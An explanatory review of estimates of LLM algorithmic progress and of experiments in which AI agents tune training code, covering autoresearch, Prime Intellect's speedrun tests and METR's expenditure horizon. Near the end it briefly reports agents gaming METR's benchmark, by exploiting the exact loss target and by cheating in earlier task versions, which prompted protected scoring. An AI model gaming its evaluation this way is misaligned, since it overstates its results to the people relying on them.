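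In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that the omitted tricks add another 2×. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts and 1.5× for the components that Gundlach and colleagues covered. Multiplied together, these factors give 9×, or about 30% a year since 2018, on top of the gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He excludes methods for handling long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

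Tests of published tweaks give little reason to expect that uncounted ones add up to much more. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared more than 40 proposed changes in one shared setup and found that most didn't help. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) did the same for 20 newer changes, and again most gains disappeared. Only two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those made training fail at 3 billion with all three random seeds. Companies may have better unpublished tweaks, but the average published one seems to add very little outside the code its inventors tested it in.

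Mixture-of-experts could account for more of the missing gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a compute advantage of more than 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, and Forethought argues that the advantage grows with compute. Using 7× instead of 2× would close about two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. But most of the better ways of scaling these models came after 2023, so the 7× figure may not apply to the period Ho and colleagues studied.

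A generous estimate assigns the whole missing factor of 6.5 to small changes. Together with the 1.3× from the ablations, they would then have contributed about 8.5×, which is 21% of 22,000× on a logarithmic scale, or 34% with the Chinchilla correction. Using the 2.7× measurement in place of the 1.3× raises those shares to 29% and 42%. All four figures are too high if better data supplied part of the missing gain.

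## Training recipes compared with better data, and the dispute over yearly rates

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count every improvement that growth in compute can't explain, so they often include gains from better training data. If most of those gains came from data, tweaks contributed less than the yearly rates suggest.

### The argument that most progress comes from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mainly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge likens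 the improvement to that of a child whose parents have coached them for one exam since birth. AI companies also pay heavily for such data, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 comparison isn't controlled, because Qwen3's dataset was also much larger. The argument also applies to some estimates more than others. Training on exam-like questions raises exam scores but does little to reduce the loss on a fixed collection of ordinary text. Ho and colleagues measured that kind of loss, so better data can't explain much of their estimate, as Byrnes points out in the discussion below *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

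Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make the gain from better data look larger than it is. Anson Ho, that estimate's lead author, gives the example of DistilBERT in an Epoch AI newsletter. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed.

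### An experiment that crosses recipes with datasets

Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment of this kind. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Most changes between them were tweaks, such as better optimizers, schedules, normalization and starting weights. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection.

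Patel and Han trained models at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and looked for the best model size at each level. Loss on one dataset would favour models trained on similar text, so they scored the models on OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

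| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

(The 15× is calculated from the yearly rate.)

On a logarithmic scale, recipes account for about a third of the two separate gains combined. The 3.7× gain is larger than the 1.3× to 2.7× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four tweaks together, which is expected because it covers more changes.

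Multiplying the two gains gives 44×, about three times the joint gain, so they overlap. But Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and found that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores. However, points don't convert into compute at a constant rate, so effects that add in points needn't multiply in compute. Each score also came from a single run.

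### How tuning and the choice of benchmark affect the result

A fair comparison of recipes requires good settings for each one, and Patel and Han concentrated on the peak learning rate. They tested a range of rates at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to the best ones. The formula had the same two exponents for every recipe except OLMo-2, but a separate multiplier for each. For OLMo-2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models. They checked at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs that the chosen rates were at or near the best.

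Their error bars for the yearly gain from recipes run from 1.19× to 1.29×, or about 2.8× to 4.6× over six years. They expect the true uncertainty to be greater because they tuned few settings. Batch size, for example, was 262,144 tokens in every run. Earlier studies found that a badly chosen learning rate could lose a factor of two, so a neglected setting could plausibly change the 3.7× by a similar amount. This would inflate the gain if it hurt the older recipes more, and only OLMo-2 had published settings for models this small.

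The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOPs despite a lower loss on a separate collection of educational pages. A benchmark on programming or law could rank the datasets and recipes differently.

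The largest runs used about 1,300 times less compute than a notable model of 2023, and some recipe changes may show a benefit only in larger runs. Patel and Han think recipe research mainly helped by making big runs possible, by preventing gradients from exploding or chips from running out of memory. Small runs seldom fail in these ways, so they may show no gain from fixing such failures.

Better data could matter less in large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text than small ones do. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times to train one. But the experiment didn't test synthetic data or material written by paid experts, which may give the leading companies their largest gains.

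### Better data or better use of it

Some of what looks like progress from better data comes from using text more sensibly. Hans Gundlach's analysis of the GPT-2 speed contest uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens for the largest GPT-2, which would mean about ten passes through OpenAI's dataset. Karpathy matched that model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, which suggests a gain of 3× to 4×. He matched the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion, which suggests a gain of about 10×.

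But Karpathy's models generally saw each page once, and he chose the amount of text to suit the size of the model. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on a larger collection of the same quality, so he credits quality alone with only 2× to 4×. By this account, part of the apparent gain from better data came from correcting training settings, as with the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

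Repeating data probably explains little of Patel and Han's 12×. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. Their higher figure for data may come from the benchmarks they used or from the small size of their models. In larger runs, OpenWebText would run out, and newer datasets would have the further advantage of being larger.

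### The yearly rates side by side

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guesses that progress in 2025 is about 4× a year. He says his team estimated 1.68× a year in 2020, but that progress has probably sped up since and the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. It is unclear whether the 4× includes cheaper hardware. If it does, and hardware improves by about 1.3× a year, everything else contributes about 3.1×.

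Anson Ho's personal best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This estimate covers all training, including post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Ho says it might change from day to day.

Other estimates also use benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 results. They then used the scale to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability had fallen. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, writing for MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, instead tracks the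 least compute anyone had used to reach each of several scores.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, in small models |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023, measured by loss |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025, measured by one benchmark |
| Amodei | about 4× | A guess for 2025, including efficiency and perhaps hardware |
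| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× to 20×, depending on method | Many benchmarks, mostly pretraining |
| Anson Ho in the Epoch AI newsletter | about 10× | A guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | The cheapest model to reach a known score, 2023–2025 |

(Mertens and colleagues report 7.5× over the whole period. The yearly rate is calculated from the midpoints of their first and last groups of models.)

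The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, gives a range of 2× to 6× a year. Over six years, 1.57× a year compounds to 15×, 3× to about 730×, 4× to about 4,100×, and 10× to 1,000,000×.

### How far the rates can be reconciled

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Patel and Han's 15× excludes the Chinchilla correction, because they gave every recipe its best model size, and it also excludes mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for large models in 2023, the Chinchilla correction contributed 3.7× and mixture-of-experts 2×. If the gains multiply, including both raises the six-year total to about 110×, or 2.2× a year.

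The yearly rate also depends on training scale. Based on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, the rate is 1.58× a year for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and Epoch AI puts it at 2.23× for those trained with 10²³. The increase comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, which happened before Patel and Han's starting point. This increase helps explain why Ho and colleagues found a faster rate, but it can't simply be added to the 1.57×.

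Post-training could account for much of the step from 3× to 10×. Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× on hard science and math tests, though this may have been largely a one-time jump. Anthropic has put post-training progress at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3× for pretraining gives 9×, close to Ho's guess, but both 3× figures are weak estimates.

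Ho also doubts that a rate of 10× a year could have held for long. It would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, but their algorithms don't look that different. A comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with about the same compute, suggests a slower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

The highest rates measure how much less compute developers need to match a known result. These developers can learn from published methods or distil an existing model, neither of which helps the first developer to reach a new level. The individual rates behind Scher's estimate range from about 2× to 30,000×, depending on the score. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic adds that newer models are more likely to be optimized for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of their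 compute from training to use.

Mertens and colleagues find both fast and slow rates in the same data. The minimum compute a major developer needed to reach a low score on the MMLU-Pro test fell 50-fold, roughly 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, roughly 60× a year. But the progress shared by all developers was about 3.5× a year, and 80–90% of performance at the frontier came from compute.

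Unpublished methods could also raise the rate inside AI companies, but only if the companies' lead over public methods keeps growing. A company that stays ten times more efficient than everyone else improves no faster than they do. To raise the yearly rate from 1.57× to 4×, the lead would have to grow by about 2.5× each year, or 270× over six years. The 61× advantage in Mertens and colleagues' study was Microsoft's lead over small developers. Microsoft is known for training small models on synthetic data, so that advantage may come more from data than from its training recipe. Secret recipe changes probably explain part, but hardly all, of the difference between the public experiment and Amodei's figure.

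### Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× since 2018

Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× for changes to the core learning algorithm leaves out the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He argues that three well-known and much higher estimates, of 3× to 4× a year, agree by coincidence. He thinks scale-dependence explains most of Ho and colleagues' rate, and double-counting probably inflates Amodei's. The third estimate is that the price of running a model of fixed quality falls by 3× a year after allowing for cheaper chips, which he attributes mostly to distillation from improving large models.

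*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats the match between training efficiency and running costs as a reason for confidence, and uses both to set its baseline. But if Byrnes is right about distillation, the match is weak evidence about tweaks.

Patel and Han's results fit his estimate reasonably well. Their 3.7× for recipes, multiplied by Byrnes's allowance of 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, gives 7× to 11×. The speed contest's 28× reduction in FLOPs could also fit despite its size, because it falls to about 6× if only about 55% of it on a logarithmic scale is useful elsewhere, which is the worst case Gundlach's comparison suggests.

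Critics of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and its earlier version raised several objections. One listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including better ways of balancing work between experts, training models to predict several tokens at once, and Muon. Byrnes then raised his guess from 3–5× to 10×. The same critic valued Muon alone at about 2×, but researchers found a gain of 1.1× to 1.4× after tuning both Muon and the optimizer it was compared with. Another critic argued that experiments as small as Gundlach and colleagues' could easily miss large gains, an objection that also applies to Patel and Han's experiments. A third wanted to count post-training, since a small model with it can match a larger one without it. Byrnes agrees that post-training is important but puts it in a different category.

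Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, is a harder case. According to one critic, it matched the HellaSwag scores of two public model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had divided its compute in the way Kaplan advised. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suggests that data might, because Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books, but he considers better-tuned hyperparameters or other unpublished methods equally possible. If tuning was the reason, DeepMind's unpublished settings in 2021 produced as large a gain as Byrnes's entire estimate for the years since 2018.

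## AI agents that tune and edit training code

People found nearly all of the improvements described so far. Since 2025, researchers have also given this work to AI agents, which edit a training program, run it, read the result and choose the next change. In early tests, agents only had to repeat what people had done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks based on known records from the GPT-2 speed contest. Models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled to reproduce the speedups, even with hints. By spring 2026, agents had helped set new records. METR counts four that contributors credited partly to agents, but grades none of them as deep. In one case, an agent found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting.

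### The autoresearch loop

The best-known example is a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's written instructions to the agent. The agent then repeats four steps:

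1. It edits the training file.
2. It trains a model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It reads the validation loss in bits per byte, a measure that stays comparable if the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise reverts it.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Because the time is fixed, a change can improve results either by helping the model learn more per token or by making the code faster. But as Karpathy points out, the best recipe depends on the chip, so people with different hardware can't compare results.

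Karpathy ran an agent for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. When he applied all the kept changes to a 24-layer version, the time needed to match GPT-2's test score fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). That is a speedup of 1.12×, an average of about 0.6% per change. Two earlier updates, made in early February, had cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, a speedup of 1.10×, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. Those updates included 8-bit arithmetic and a larger batch.

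Some of the 20 changes corrected oversights. The agent found that the attention code lacked a scaling factor and that one set of embeddings had no regularization (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch*, 2026).

Karpathy reported that the gains added up, unlike those in many of the experiments that combined separately tested components. The loop makes this more likely because the agent tests each edit on top of the ones it has already kept. A change that only repeats the benefit of an earlier one shows no gain, so the agent discards it. Testing 700 changes also produces some that seem to help only by chance. The run on the larger model was an independent check on the 20 kept changes as a whole, but it doesn't show how many of them helped.

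### Whether the agent does more than tune

Critics argued that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for settings and model designs. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Karpathy's reply that earlier automated searches were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from previous experiments and search the internet. A Hacker News commenter accepted this in theory but argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the agent's actual changes much faster. Karpathy disagreed, but said that without more specific instructions the agent does default to something like hyperparameter tuning.

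His second round supports both sides. He told the agent to look for ideas in the code from the GPT-2 speed contest, and the time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Most of what the agent tried was still tuning, but it also wrote components that were new to nanochat, including an extra connection between layers, and some of them helped. These components were inspired by people's work.

Another commenter objected that a five-minute run favors changes that speed up early learning, even if they limit how good the model eventually becomes. Karpathy's test on the 24-layer model partly addresses this, since that model trained for almost two hours, which is still very short by commercial standards.

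### Agents against classical search

Ferreira and colleagues could test the criticism directly because they compared classical search methods on Karpathy's training program. They gave language models the same 24-hour budget and starting settings as the classical methods. Those settings scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

Four of the nine methods used language models. In one, the model was given the results so far and suggested values for the same 14 hyperparameters that the classical methods tuned. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the statistical model in Bayesian optimization with a language model. The fourth was Karpathy's approach, in which the agent edits the code freely.

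| Method | Language model | Average best result | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Suggesting 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| LLAMBO, better version | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Editing code | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 0.9910 | 19% |
| Editing code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9814 | 12% |
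| Editing code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |

Within the fixed set of 14 hyperparameters, the language models did badly. LLAMBO tried a wide range of settings but kept running out of memory. Its two versions crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though the model had access to every earlier crash. TPE and CMA-ES update the probabilities they use to pick the next trial after each failure, so they soon avoid the settings that cause crashes. A language model has to work out which settings those are from a long list of numbers, and these models didn't do so reliably.

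The model that suggested settings directly, by contrast, almost never crashed, but it stayed close to the starting point. Its average move from one trial to the next was about a seventh as large as TPE's, and it achieved about 4% of TPE's improvement. The memory failures that Ferreira and colleagues emphasise can't explain this result.

These results come from fairly small models, and the group switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. The results don't show how well a frontier model would do with the same 14 settings.

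Editing code let the language models use what they knew about training, and here a stronger model helped. Opus 4.6 came within 0.0002 of TPE, a negligible difference because each method's results varied by about ten times as much between searches. Opus could change anything in the program, while TPE could change only 14 numbers, but this freedom gave Opus no measurable advantage in 24 hours. The comparison leaves out the time the language model spends generating its edits.

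Classical search also had some human help. The group's program collected the 14 hyperparameters automatically by looking for constants named in capital letters, but Karpathy had chosen which constants to expose this way, and the group set the ranges by hand. An agent that edits code can find a missing scaling factor, which no search over those 14 numbers could.

The best method, Centaur, combined the two. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but in 30% of them a language model receives the proposal, along with CMA-ES's current best guess, step size and covariance matrix, and can replace it. The model almost always replaced the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the model chose the settings. With Opus 4.6 the hybrid reached 0.9739, about 20% more improvement than TPE. With the smallest Qwen model, which was too weak to edit code usefully, it still reached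 0.9766, slightly better than TPE and much more consistent than CMA-ES alone.

### Two weeks on the optimizer contest

In spring 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work for about two weeks on a separate track of the GPT-2 contest. Contestants in this track may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and related hyperparameters. They are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s.

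| Session | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First, working separately | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps |
| After exchanging notes | – | 3,205 |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Opus 4.7 beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%. But the agents depended heavily on human work. Before the third session, people had overtaken both agents, and the agents' final recipes used several of the new human methods, including Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer. Opus found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect restarted it, which led it to check the contest's public submissions again. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

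In another session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents generated many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

That failure may partly reflect how the agents tested ideas. They didn't always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, a mistake that distorted many published optimizer comparisons. GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect thinks the agents rejected some promising methods too early, including Soap in the first session. By the third session, both agents' best recipes used Soap for some of the layers. Most ideas from human contestants also fail, so one unsuccessful session is limited evidence about what agents can invent.

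The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time, and for Opus's last recipe this saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

People intervened in the agents' work about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to correct a broken rule or restart an agent. Opus repeatedly declared the search finished and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours of the first session. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few hyperparameters.

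### Newer models without internet access

Three months later Prime Intellect repeated the test with 18 models and 153 runs, this time without internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, while people had by then reached 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train a model with its recipe eight times and beat the target loss by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The table gives some results from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

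| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the human improvement | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

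Fable 5 came much closer to the human record than any other model, but it also ran the longest. After 24 hours it led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the 54 steps by which two runs of the same model typically differed at that point. Prime Intellect usually started three runs per model and continued only the best one, so the figures describe a good run rather than a typical one.

In the spring, with access to human submissions, more computing power and much more time, GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps. Without the submissions, it improved on the baseline by less than 2%. This suggests that the submissions had helped, but the differences in computing power and time make it impossible to say how much of the gap came from access alone.

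NanoGPT-Bench, an independent benchmark from the company Intology, produced a similar result. Agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. According to Prime Intellect's summary, they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, all close to published ones that they could have learned from their training data. The models differed in how carefully they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful type of normalization this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three seeds, removed components that had stopped helping, and retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes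 that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of the noise in their results, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured it themselves. In 42 runs they also found that repeating a training run with the same seed changes the loss a little, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller gains by testing two recipes on the same seed.

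Some agents also used small simulations to avoid training runs, which take more compute. Kimi K3 looked for better coefficients for the formula that Muon uses to push a matrix's singular values towards 1. The standard coefficients leave these values between about 0.68 and 1.13. In a simulation, Kimi K3 found coefficients that put them all between 0.999 and 1.001. But when it trained a model with them, the loss was slightly higher (3.289 instead of 3.287), so the more exact calculation brought no benefit.

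Results on this track can overstate the practical gain, because optimizers aren't penalized for slower steps. Prime Intellect itself isn't sure that methods developed this way would work in real training runs.

### What a 1% improvement costs

Announcements of successful agents rarely include the cost of the search. In June 2026, for example, CLS announced that a system from the startup Recursive had achieved the best results on nanochat, the GPT-2 contest and kernel benchmarks (*Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, 2026). To judge such a result, a company would need to know what people could have achieved with the same money.

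In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets, and the person for larger ones.

METR estimated the human effort from interviews with two of the contest's contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model had underestimated the hours for the six records from the interviews, and correcting for that raised its estimate to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

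This cost stayed roughly constant while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In a standard model of research, the effort needed for each further 1% gain grows as A^β, where A is the efficiency already achieved. Here A doubled while the cost stayed about the same, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0, which means improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Before January 2025, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% gain cost only about $200.

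The $2,500 estimate is probably too low. It leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the records and the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours on this in a year when he set 18 records, or 28 hours per record. Including that time would roughly double the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews. The estimate also leaves out computing costs, but those were small, with each of the two contributors spending about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records.

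METR then ran six models on the contest's March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend about $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of $0. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300.

With $3,300, Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.3%, the same as human work would have bought at METR's rate. Spending the rest of its budget raised the agent's improvement to only about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%.

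The horizon depends strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' improvement is less sensitive to this assumption. Between the last two rows, the human cost quadruples, but the improvement at Opus 4.8's horizon only rises from 1.3% to 1.4%. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. METR thinks a better set-up would make them much cheaper, but doesn't expect that to do much to raise the agents' maximum improvement.

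### Why more spending stops helping

METR explains this pattern with an "apple-picking" model. An agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent finds these quickly, and further spending then adds little.

Under this model, even if the first $3,000 buys more improvement from an agent than from a person, ten such runs would buy less than ten times as much, because later runs would mostly look for the same kinds of improvement that the first had already made. The model also predicts that agents will do worse on a program that other agents have already tuned. The March record included at least one AI-generated change, so METR's agents may have had less left to find.

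Opus 4.8's results in the two contests fit this pattern. The model cut the number of steps by 8% when it started from Prime Intellect's baseline, which lacked the latest human improvements. It cut the training time by about 1.5% when it started from a program that people had improved 78 times. People also made faster progress when more known techniques were left to import, so the difference between the two results doesn't by itself show that agents are more limited than people.

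It is also unclear how long agents' returns will keep falling faster than people's. Fable 5, which METR didn't test, was still improving after several days in Prime Intellect's experiment. If an agent's returns fall no faster than a person's, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon.

METR's measure also covers only agents working alone. A person who supplies the ideas and uses an agent for the tuning might do better than either would alone.

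### Gains that vanished on re-testing

In METR's experiment, the final programs from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were no faster than the original when METR ran them again. The agents had seemed to make progress because they tried many changes and kept the luckiest results. METR did at least 40 reruns of every version that seemed to set a new best time, and the better models' gains shrank too.

The contest's maintainer then reviewed the main changes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. METR estimated that those changes produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

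The agents' best changes resembled human contributions. Opus 4.8 devoted a larger share of the steps to the last stage of training, which uses longer stretches of text. This let it shorten the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390, a gain of 0.6% to 0.8%. GPT-5.5 found from the step times in its own logs that loading the data was slow, and rewrote that code for a gain of 0.4%.

The rejected changes exploited the exact loss target of 3.28. One kept training past the end of the schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. Another stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. Such changes would help little with any other model. Much of the rest was the kind of tuning the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, and most rearranged the same few settings.

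Agents also cheated in earlier versions of METR's task, so METR moved several jobs from the agents to a protected program, which now measures the time, checks that the model starts untrained and calculates the loss. Prime Intellect used similar protections and found no cheating in hundreds of automatic audits of its August runs.

Agents can look better than they are when they reproduce improvements from their training data. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to later records. METR discarded those results. It started the main experiment from a recent record because none of the models showed any knowledge of later ones.

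### How often agents change the learning method

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) measured how often agents go beyond tuning. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ten research programs to improve, with four hours on one GPU for each. The programs covered different kinds of training, mostly adapting or compressing existing models. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a test the agent could not run. The original program scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

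The average score was 0.166, and Opus 5 did best with 0.250. The agent made the program worse in 124 of 290 attempts. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and adjusted things like hyperparameters, training length or model capacity. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the 122 that changed the learning procedure.

Setting the models to reason for longer raised the share that changed the learning procedure from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The bolder changes may not have caused the better scores, because a model that reasons for longer may also write and test its code more carefully. Changes to the learning procedure also include new training objectives and changes to the data, which go beyond tweaks. Even so, the results suggest that the preference for tuning depends partly on how the agent is set up. Karpathy's second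 round, in which new instructions led to new components, also suggests this.

Agents can already achieve larger gains in ordinary programs that nobody has optimized so heavily. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) tested how well 16 agents, including one using GPT-6 Astra, could speed up 32 programs, none of them training code. The two Claude agents each made at least 22 programs at least twice as fast, while the others did so for 8 to 17. Nearly a third of the other agents' correct solutions gave a speedup of less than 1.25×.

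## What automated tuning could add to the pace of AI progress

AI companies also use agents to speed up their own training. The clearest published example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on versions chosen by an automatic test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which sped up an important kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

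### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

The two figures differ because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the running time. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the run takes 1 − p + p/s of its original time. With s = 1.23, the kernel's own time falls by 18.7%, so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel took about 5.3% of the run. If the 23% is instead a reduction in the kernel's time, the share is 4.3%. The table shows what further work on the same kernel could achieve.

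| Speedup of the kernel | Time for the whole run | Speedup of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23× | 99.0% | 1.01× |
| 2× | 97.3% | 1.03× |
| 10× | 95.2% | 1.05× |
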